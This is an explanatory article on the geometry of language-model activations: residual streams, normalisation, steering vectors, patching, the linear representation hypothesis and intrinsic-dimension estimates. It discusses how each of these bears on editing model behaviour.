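# The geometry of activations in large language models and how it affects editing

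## Activations, and what it means to edit them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, at every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space. Over a large body of text, a model produces millions of these points, and their geometry includes how many directions they spread over, how far they lie from the origin, and whether the shapes they form are flat or bent. This geometry has practical consequences because researchers can overwrite activations while a model runs. Changing the numbers at one layer can shift the sentiment of the output or make the model refuse a request it would have answered. Researchers usually develop an edit on a limited set of prompts and want it to work on all others. Whether it does depends partly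 on where the activations for those other prompts lie.

### How a model builds an activation

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model usually generates text. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (its embedding), a stack of layers transforms the vectors, and a final linear map turns the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the open model from Meta that Braun studies, the stack has 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 entries.

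The layers do not replace the vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*: at any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer, or block, contributes twice:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(N(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(N(x')).$$

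Here x is the vector entering the block, Attn is the attention sublayer, FFN is the feedforward sublayer (many papers write MLP) and N is a normalisation step. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weighted sum of linear projections of the current and preceding tokens' vectors and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feedforward sublayer then processes each token separately. By the middle of the stack, the vector for the word "bank" therefore depends on the text before it, and the same word's activation differs from one document to another. The *context* of an activation therefore has to include the prompt, the token's position and the preceding text.

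Since the stream is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds after layer 13 enters it in the same way as a vector that layer 13 computed. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything in the stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. Attention can also carry the added vector to later tokens.

The axes of this space are arbitrary. If you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves the same. This argument sets aside normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a step that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling. Rotation preserves lengths, angles and shapes but changes the individual entries of an activation, so a single entry means little by itself.

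### What normalisation removes

Modern models normalise immediately before each sublayer, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes. The sublayer receives a rescaled copy, and the stream itself keeps its length. The most common choice is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which equals $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

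$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where ⊙ means entry by entry. Before the gain, every output has length $\sqrt d$, so the operation pushes all of space radially onto one sphere. The gain then stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt d\,|g_i|$, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, work out.

LayerNorm does slightly more. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, break its core into simple steps: remove the vector's component along the all-ones direction (that is, subtract the mean of the entries), normalise what remains, and multiply by $\sqrt d$. A gain and a learned offset b follow. With Π for the removal of the all-ones component, *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) writes the whole as

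$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt d\;\mathrm{diag}(g)\,\frac{\Pi x}{\sqrt{\|\Pi x\|^2 + d\,\varepsilon}} + b,$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With either method, multiplying an activation by a positive number leaves the next sublayer's input unchanged (up to the effect of ε), so that input depends almost entirely on the activation's direction. Length still matters, because the sublayer adds its output to the unnormalized vector, and the longer that vector is, the less a given addition turns it. The same is true of a vector added by hand. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns it by about 27 degrees if the activation has length 20, but by less than 6 degrees if it has length 100. An edit of fixed size therefore has a larger effect where norms are small, and how much this matters depends on how much the norms of natural activations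 vary.

### Steering, patching and changes to the weights

The simplest edit adds one fixed vector. If x is the activation at a chosen layer, then *steering* replaces it with

$$y = x + \alpha s,$$

where s is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gives this as the standard form, and single directions of this kind do shift a good many behaviours.

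The vector s usually comes from a contrast. The researcher collects one set of prompts that express the behaviour and another set that do not, runs the model on both, records the activation at the same layer each time, and subtracts the means:

$$s = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} x_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} x_j^{-}.$$

When the prompts come in pairs, this difference of means equals the mean of the paired differences, and the method is called *contrastive activation addition*. One of Braun's datasets concerns a preference for immediate reward. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and Braun records the activation at that letter. Subtraction removes whatever the shared text contributes equally to both copies. The resulting vector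 is meant to represent impatience, but it also includes anything else that differs systematically between the two sets. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would also include the difference between the letters B and A.

*Patching* substitutes where steering adds. The researcher runs the model on a source input, keeps the activation $x_{\mathrm{src}}$, and puts all or part of it in the place of the activation x on a target input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a general formula for replacing part of a vector. When the parts are at right angles to each other, it reduces to

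$$y = x + P\,(x_{\mathrm{src}} - x),$$

where P projects onto the chosen subspace. If P is the identity, the whole vector changes hands. Patching thus brings every activation to the same value inside the subspace, however far it has to travel, whereas steering moves every activation by the same amount from wherever it started.

A researcher can also leave the activations alone and change the weights that produce them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of edit on one footing. A linear layer with input h computes Wh + b. Change W by ΔW and b by Δb, and the output moves by

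$$\Delta W\,h + \Delta b.$$

Steering adds only a constant, Δb. A weight edit adds ΔW h, which depends on the input, so the same edit can change one activation a lot and another hardly at all. Methods for editing a single fact rely on this.

For small changes, editing activations and editing weights overlap a good deal in their effects. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare a small shift in the input of a feedforward sublayer with a small change to the sublayer's weights. To first order, the two effects have the same form except for one term that comes from the sublayer's output matrix, and an edit after that matrix can supply the term. They favour editing later still, after the whole block, where the edit acts on the full residual stream, including what attention contributed.

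An edit *transfers* if it is derived in one context and has the same intended effect in another. Transfer depends on the model's behaviour, so an edit can transfer even if the two contexts call for numerically different vectors. Steering relies on transfer, because a vector computed at the last letter of a multiple-choice prompt is then applied to free text, at token positions that were not used to compute it. Braun calls a feature's direction *universal* if it points the same way in every context and language, even if its length differs. A common example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "actor" to "actress" is roughly parallel to the step from "Mann" to "Frau". If the directions inside language models were universal, one vector per behaviour might be enough; otherwise the edit has to depend on the context. Universality would not guarantee transfer, though, since norms may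 differ between contexts and later layers may respond differently to the same edit.

### A curve with one coordinate and many dimensions

Whether a direction can be the same everywhere depends on the shape of the set that the activations form. Three properties of that shape are easy to run together. The *span* is the number of linear directions over which the points spread, for which effective rank is a common measure. The *norm* is their distance from the origin. *Curvature* measures how quickly the set bends away from a straight line or a flat sheet. Span also differs from *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point within the set. An invented example keeps all of this apart:

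$$\gamma(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos mt, \sin mt), \qquad 0 \le t < 2\pi.$$

The parameter t is like the position of a clock hand. The first two entries determine t, so it is the only coordinate needed to locate a point on the curve, and the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1.

The curve spans all 2m dimensions because sines and cosines of different frequencies are linearly independent. If t is uniform over the circle, every entry has mean zero and variance 1/2, and no two entries are correlated. A researcher who looked only at variances and correlations would therefore see a round cloud in 2m dimensions and could not tell that a single number, t, generates it.

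The norm is constant because each pair of coordinates contributes cos² kt + sin² kt = 1 to the squared norm. The m pairs sum to m, so every point lies at distance √m from the origin. The coefficient of variation of the norm (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is therefore zero.

The curve also bends everywhere, and by the same amount at every t. Its curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{1^4 + 2^4 + \cdots + m^4}}{1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + m^2},$$

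which for m = 2 comes to about 0.82.

So a set can have one intrinsic dimension, span many dimensions, have constant norm and curve throughout, and measuring one of these properties mostly does not determine the others. A straight segment also has one coordinate, but it spans only one dimension. Multiplying γ(t) by 2 + cos t gives a curve that still has one coordinate and spans 2m dimensions, but its norm varies by a factor of three. The one link between the properties is that a continuous path of constant norm has to bend, because a sphere contains no straight segments, though not every path that bends has constant norm.

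Now suppose that someone wants to edit points on this curve. Take m = 2, and let the aim be to advance t by a quarter turn. At t = 0 the right change is

$$s = \gamma(\pi/2) - \gamma(0) = (-1, 1, -2, 0).$$

At t = π, on the far side of the circle, the right change is (1, −1, −2, 0). Its last two entries match those of s, but its first two have the opposite signs. Adding s gives (−2, 1, −1, 0), which is 2.83 from the intended point. The unedited activation was only 2.45 away, so the edit moved it farther from the intended point. The edit also raised the norm from 1.41 to 2.45. Rescaling the result to its old norm cuts the distance to 2, but the vector is still at right angles to the intended one.

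Smaller steps limit the problem but do not avoid it. The curve's direction at one point is perpendicular to its direction 90 degrees further on if m = 1, about 50 degrees further on if m = 2, and about 11 degrees if m = 10. The more dimensions the curve spans, the shorter the stretch over which one fixed direction is useful, even though a single coordinate is enough to locate any point on the curve.

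Averaging over more starting points does not solve the problem either. If the points are spread evenly around the curve and each moves a quarter turn, their mean is zero both before and after, so the difference of means is the zero vector even though every point has moved.

Patching has a different weakness here, which is that it can move a vector off the curve without changing its norm. If we take the first pair of entries from one point and the second pair from another, the norm is still √2, but no value of t produces the patched vector unless the two points coincide or lie exactly half a turn apart.

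However, rotating the first pair of entries by 90 degrees and the second pair by 180 advances t by a quarter turn at every point. The resulting change is a matrix times the activation, which a weight edit can produce but a fixed steering vector cannot. Real activations may not resemble this curve. Measurements of how closely they do help show when a change that works at one point is also right at another.

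## One direction added in every context

A fixed vector fails on the curve above because the right change depends on where the activation starts. Many researchers expect that in real models, a concept such as positive sentiment, or French as opposed to English, corresponds to one direction that is the same in every context, so a researcher only has to add a vector in that direction. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which grew out of the parallel steps between word embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern wording (networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space) to 2022, and counts 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025.

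### From a direction to a prediction

The most exact statement comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They work at the very end of the stack, with the vector λ(x) from which the model computes its next-word probabilities, and with a second vector γ(y) for every word y in the vocabulary:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

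"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything about the output that can vary on its own. Male⇒female turns "king" into "queen", and English⇒French turns "king" into "roi". Either change can happen without the other, and both together give "reine", so the two concepts are *causally separable*. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently of each other.

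A concept W then has a direction in two places. On the word side, there is a vector $\bar\gamma_W$ such that γ("queen") − γ("king"), and the difference for every other pair of words that differ only in W, is a positive multiple of it. On the context side, there is a vector $\bar\lambda_W$ that plays the same role for pairs of contexts that differ only in how likely they make W, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Park and colleagues prove that these directions satisfy

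$$\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

The prediction about steering follows quickly. Let W be male⇒female, so that γ("queen") − γ("king") equals $a\bar\gamma_W$ for some positive number a. Add $c\bar\lambda_W$ to the activation, and the log-odds of "queen" against "king" become

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) + c\,a\,\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W.$$

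The first term is the log-odds before the edit, and the second does not contain λ, so the vector raises the log-odds by the same amount after every prompt. For a separable concept such as capitalisation, the corresponding second term is zero, so the odds of "King" against "king" do not change.

"The same effect" here means the same shift in log-odds. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 1% to only 7%. The number a can differ between word pairs, so one vector may shift "roi" and "reine" by more or less than it shifts "king" and "queen".

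There is a complication about angles. If you multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, but the angles between concept directions change. Training therefore does not settle which directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues settle it themselves, by choosing an inner product under which separable concepts should come out perpendicular. The same choice converts a word-side direction into a steering vector:

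$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make a related point about probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so the direction that detects a concept need not be the direction to add.

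### How well the prediction holds up

Park and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb forms, country and capital, and four language pairs. For each concept, they left out one word pair, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs, and checked whether the omitted pair lined up with the average. For 26 concepts, it lined up much better than random word pairs did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French⇒Spanish direction, built only from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male⇒female direction could not. When they edited the activation after "Long live the", a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five.

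They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. I put little weight on this finding because Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random concepts were nearly perpendicular, as vectors in high-dimensional spaces usually are.

The larger gap is that the theorem covers only the last layer, where a single linear map separates the activation from the output. Lee and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about a vector added at layer 13, because the layers above are nonlinear and the size of the shift may then depend on λ. Yet in experiments, probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle layers, which the theorem does not cover. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

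The hypothesis also varies in strength from paper to paper. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is refuted by counterexamples such as the circular arrangement of weekdays. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best illustration is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first used linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone, which reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" later reached 99%, which showed that the model did encode the information linearly.

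A probe can show that a feature is linearly readable without showing that the model uses it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a "truth direction" that lets a simple probe pick out true statements across many topics and datasets. This is good evidence that a direction can be stable across contexts, but establishing that later layers rely on it requires an intervention, such as an edit.

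*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored and linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a few thousand dimensions can hold far more than a few thousand features. But a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. When a model stores many more features than that, adding one feature's vector must interfere slightly with some of the others.

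### The first steering results

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced *activation addition* in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference to the activations near the start of an unrelated prompt, and the model produced affectionate continuations. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

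Turner and colleagues tested sentiment by having the model continue a film review in the opposite tone. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding the vector raised the success rate from 42% to 67% for negative reviews and from 14% to 27% for positive ones. It also made the text less fluent, raising the disfluency score for negative reviews from 6.1 to 15.2. Turner and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a direction that stays about the same across a broad class of inputs, though they also say that they tried various prompt pairs until the demonstrations worked.

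Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Their method uses hundreds of pairs instead of one, which averages out much of the noise. They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions, as Braun later did, and added them at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the impatient answer on the reward questions was 0.49 with no intervention, 0.66 with the vector, 0.81 with a system prompt asking for impatience, and 0.94 with both. Across the seven behaviours they tested, the vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four, and the combination beat the prompt alone on five. The vector failed on sycophancy in this test, lowering the score from 0.63 to 0.60.

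Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same multiple-choice questions. For sycophancy, the steering vector's effect carried over to free text, but the effect of fine-tuning did not. Larger multipliers on the vector degraded the text, so the researchers kept its strength within a limited range.

### Plain addition against newer methods

Most recent comparisons use *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts with short descriptions such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A language model gives each steered answer 0 to 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero, and an edit that makes the model repeat the concept incoherently does not score well.

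Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of edit on ten of these concepts. Besides using the difference of means, they trained steering vectors by gradient descent. A trained vector is still added unchanged in every context, but it is chosen for its effect on the output. They compared these edits with direct changes to a weight matrix and with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to frozen weights. The ranges cover three training objectives, including their own.

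| Edit | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Vector from difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.45–1.65 | 1.58–1.65 |
| LoRA | 1.52–1.65 | 1.32–1.64 |
| Direct weight change | 1.45–1.64 | 1.13–1.43 |

The difference of means about doubles the unedited model's score but scores well below every other method. On a separate personality test it barely helped, with accuracy of 53% and 55% in the two models, compared with 50% without an edit, while trained vectors reached 88 to 99%. A trained vector is also fixed and added regardless of the prompt, yet it does about as well as LoRA. The weakness therefore seems to come mostly from how researchers find the vector, and much less from the restriction to plain addition. With only ten concepts, small differences between the trained methods mean little.

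A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions steered poorly in the original *AxBench* comparison. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only the directions that scored well for their effect on the model's output. This nearly tripled the steering scores, bringing them to 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

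Other methods have since scored higher than simple mean differences. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the same scoring to text written for different levels of cognitive difficulty. At the level "Understand", contrastive activation addition scores 0.752 and the paper's own method, which finds the edit by gradient ascent, scores 0.950. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation edits to mimic the effect of a prompt, and reports higher scores than prompting and several variants of LoRA on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, though the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. It also reports that adding steering to a prompt improves instruction-following over the prompt alone, but makes some models' output less coherent.

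These scores need careful interpretation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chooses the steering strength for each concept from 20 settings, because no single strength suits every concept. Prompting has no strength to tune, so only steering gets to use the best of several results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the concepts in *AxBench* come from sparse autoencoders and are often very fine-grained, and that its test prompts are sampled at random rather than designed to test particular concepts. Even when the average score is good, the vector can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual prompts.

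### Subspaces and cones

A concept with more than two values may need more than one direction. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the extended hypothesis as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad v_f(x) \in V_f,$$

where Ψ(x) is the activation, F(x) is the set of features present in the input, ρ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is present, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1 in a subspace V_f reserved for that feature. If v_f never changes, this is the original hypothesis with one direction per feature. Otherwise the subspace is the same in every context but the position inside it varies. As Yao and colleagues point out, that is still a linear claim, since an invertible linear map takes subspaces to subspaces just as it takes lines to lines.

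Suppose French, German and Spanish sit at the corners of a triangle in a two-dimensional subspace. Moving from French to Spanish requires a different vector than moving from German to Spanish, so adding a single vector can't do both. Patching works from either language because it sets both coordinates to their Spanish values, wherever they started. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents concepts with several categories this way, as polytopes (the general term for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra), and tests the theory on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

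A different extension is the *concept cone*, a set of directions that all have the same effect, as do their positive combinations. The equations at the start of this section show how one could arise. A steering vector v must satisfy $v^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0$ and be perpendicular to every separable concept that should stay fixed. If there are d − 1 independent concepts to keep fixed, only one direction qualifies. If there are only r, and no combination of them reproduces $\bar\gamma_W$, the suitable vectors fill a cone of d − r dimensions, because the sum of any two suitable vectors is also suitable.

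Of the two extensions, only the cone lets a researcher add the same vector in every context. Any vector inside the cone works, so two research groups could find quite different vectors for positive sentiment and both be right. With a many-valued feature, the directions inside the subspace have different effects, and the correct one depends on the starting value. Researchers have also studied refusal in these terms, and early work described it as a single direction.

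### Straight edits on curved sets

Adding a fixed direction can work even if activations lie on a curved set. One reason is that the log-odds formula doesn't restrict where λ lies. If later layers compute a concept's value with a fixed linear function $w^\top x$, then adding αs changes the result by $\alpha\, w^\top s$ at every point, however the set of activations curves. The edited vector can still produce the intended output even if it misses the point on the curve where a natural example would lie, as it did in the clock example. Someone who holds the flat view can therefore accept that activations lie on a curved set and still deny that edits have to stay on it.

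The other reason is that a small step hardly notices a bend. On the clock curve with m = 2, a straight step matching an advance of 0.1 radians misses the curve by about 9% of the step's length. For an advance of 0.01 radians the miss is about 1%. The same holds for the model's response. Let F(x) be the log-odds of positive over negative sentiment, as a smooth function of the activation x at some middle layer. Then

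$$F(x + \alpha s) \approx F(x) + \alpha\,\nabla F(x)^\top s + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, s^\top H(x)\, s,$$

where ∇F is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For small α the last term is negligible, and the response is a straight line in α.

Xu and colleagues find that in Gemma and Qwen, the log-odds of the target concept rise almost linearly at low intervention strength, then more slowly, and eventually level off. The log-odds of a coherent, relevant answer peak near zero strength and fall as strength increases. The pattern is much the same for steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes.

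The hypothesis predicts more than a straight response to strength, though. The slope $\nabla F(x)^\top s$ depends on x unless F is linear, as it is at the last layer. If the contrast prompts and the new prompts lie in a small region, such as reviews of recent films, the slope may hardly change between them. Over a wider range of text, the response could be straight for every prompt but have a slope of 3 for one and −1 for another.

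## How many dimensions activations occupy

How widely one steering vector works depends partly on how many dimensions activations vary in. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and one published measure of the residual stream's dimension is about 90% of that, or nearly 3,700. Other papers report between about 10 and 20 for models of the same width. Most of this gap arises because the large numbers measure span and the small ones measure intrinsic dimension. Both matter for editing, since a vector can point in a direction along which activations rarely vary, or it can fit their overall spread and still be the wrong change for most of the activations it is added to.

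### Effective rank

To compute effective rank, a researcher puts many activations into a table with one row per token, subtracts the average row, and finds the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. Each singular value measures the spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions, the *principal components*, and its square is proportional to the variance there. Dividing the singular values by their sum turns them into shares, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

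$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If 100 singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each of the 100 has a share of 1/100 and the effective rank is 100. If only two are nonzero and one is three times the other, the effective rank is about 1.75, because the weaker direction counts as less than a full dimension.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activations each from the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feedforward outputs at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The residual stream and feedforward outputs had an effective rank of around 90% of the width. The attention outputs, before the model adds them to the stream, reached only about 60%. The same gap appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, and on several datasets.

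They also measured how many of these directions the model's predictions depend on. They set the activations to zero, restored the principal components one at a time from largest to smallest, and recorded how much of the lost predictive accuracy came back. Recovering 99% of the lost accuracy took 39.1% of the components (about 1,600) for attention outputs, 95.3% for feedforward outputs, and 96.9% (about 3,970) for the residual stream.

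These percentages have different baselines, however. Zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, while zeroing the stream itself removes all information about the text from the later layers' input. The experiment also restores directions in order of variance rather than by how much they reduce the loss, so a better choice of directions might recover the loss with fewer than 3,970. The result does show that some directions in which the residual stream varies very little still affect the output.

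Attention's lower figure has a partial explanation in the weights. The sublayer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector z and multiplies it by an output matrix. If O is that matrix, with z as a row vector, then the variance of the result along a unit direction e is

$$\mathrm{Var}(zOe) = \|Oe\|^2\;\mathrm{Var}(z\hat v), \qquad \hat v = \frac{Oe}{\|Oe\|}.$$

The first factor depends only on the weights and the second only on what the heads produce. Wang and colleagues find that the output matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, which further compresses the heads' combined output. They suggest that overlap between heads causes this. In the standard design, the heads together have exactly enough dimensions to fill the space, so any overlap leaves part of it unused.

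Activations can have a high effective rank even when a few directions hold most of the variance. Suppose that in a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten directions share 70% of the variance equally and the other 4,086 share the remaining 30% equally. Effective rank uses singular values, which are square roots of variances, so the many small directions dominate the sum and the effective rank is about 3,450, or 84% of the width. Applying the same formula to the variances gives about 112, which is less than 3% of the width. Both versions appear in the literature, so two papers could report very different dimensions for identical activations even if both use linear methods.

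### TwoNN and GRIDE

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension use only the distances between activations. They rely on the fact that in a D-dimensional set, the volume within distance r of a point grows as r to the power D.

The simplest estimator, *TwoNN*, needs the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, set out the derivation. It assumes that activations have constant density around each point, at least as far as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/ρ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so

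$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \rho\right) = \rho^{-D}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio therefore has an average of 1/D, and the estimate from N activations is

$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

On a line, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. The median ratio of these two distances falls to 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0007 in 1,000 dimensions, so small errors in the distances have large effects on the estimated dimension.

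*GRIDE* extends this to more distant neighbours. For each activation, it takes the ratio μ of the distance to neighbour 2j over the distance to neighbour j. Under the same assumption of constant density, now over a larger region, the ratio has the distribution that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, give as

$$f(\mu) = \frac{D\,(\mu^D - 1)^{j-1}}{B(j,j)\;\mu^{D(2j-1)+1}},$$

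where B is the beta function, a normalising constant here. Setting j = 1 recovers TwoNN. A computer searches for the value of D that makes the observed ratios most likely, and the researcher repeats the search for several values of j. With very near neighbours, noise can hide the true dimension, and with very distant ones, curvature distorts the estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for a range of j over which the estimate hardly changes, and report the value there.

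Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ widely for the same data and both be correct. The toy curve γ from the opening section, with m = 2,048, has an effective rank of 4,096 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. TwoNN would return about 1 from 10,000 random points on the curve, but GRIDE with the 64th and 128th neighbours would return a number in the hundreds, because at that range the curve has already wound through many of its dimensions. An effective rank of 90% is therefore compatible with a low intrinsic dimension, and an intrinsic dimension is hard to interpret without knowing the scale at which it was measured.

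### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues ran GRIDE on five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They sampled 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web collection, and kept the activation of each passage's last token. In every model, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10. It rose to a peak and then fell across the layers. The peak usually started around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and mostly ended by layer 20, though in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A smaller peak followed near the last layer.

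The peak seems to reflect something the models learn about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the same texts, the estimate stayed low at every layer, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The layers at the peak were also the first whose activations worked reasonably well for classifying sentiment and toxicity. This fits the earlier observation that steering tends to work best in the middle layers, but Cheng and colleagues did not edit any activations, so the connection is only suggestive.

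Estimates are similar for multiple-choice questions. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra et al., 2024) estimates how many dimensions Llama-3-8B's last-token activations occupy across about 9,000 exam questions. The estimate was 2.5 after the first attention block. It may be so low because the prompts share a format and the last token's activation does not yet contain much information that distinguishes one question from another. The estimate peaked at 14 near layer 16. Putting five worked examples before the question raised the peak to 16.5, and fine-tuning the model on the task instead raised it to 21. Llama-2-7B showed no such peak.

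*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) extended the comparison to 28 models. It also reports a rise and fall on multiple-choice prompts, but the pattern is clearer in the outputs of the feedforward sublayers than in the residual stream, where the changes are more gradual. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports intrinsic dimensions of 1 to 3% of the width in six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. That would be 8 to 23 dimensions in a model of width 768. Mabrok describes the profile over the layers as an hourglass rather than a hump, so the results agree more on the size of the intrinsic dimension than on how it changes across layers.

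An early peak also appears in models trained on proteins and images. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged the activations over each protein sequence or image. In protein models, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, rising with model size, then stayed between 5 and 7 for a long stretch of layers. In image models, the peaks were similar, but the estimate fell only to about 22. The dimension after the peak therefore depends on the data or the training task, so the low values in protein models can't be assumed to hold for language models.

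### What the estimates depend on

Comparisons of intrinsic dimension can easily mislead when one group's sample contains many more distinct words than the other's. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 activations for each. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer, but their sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When both groups were limited to 25 words each, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

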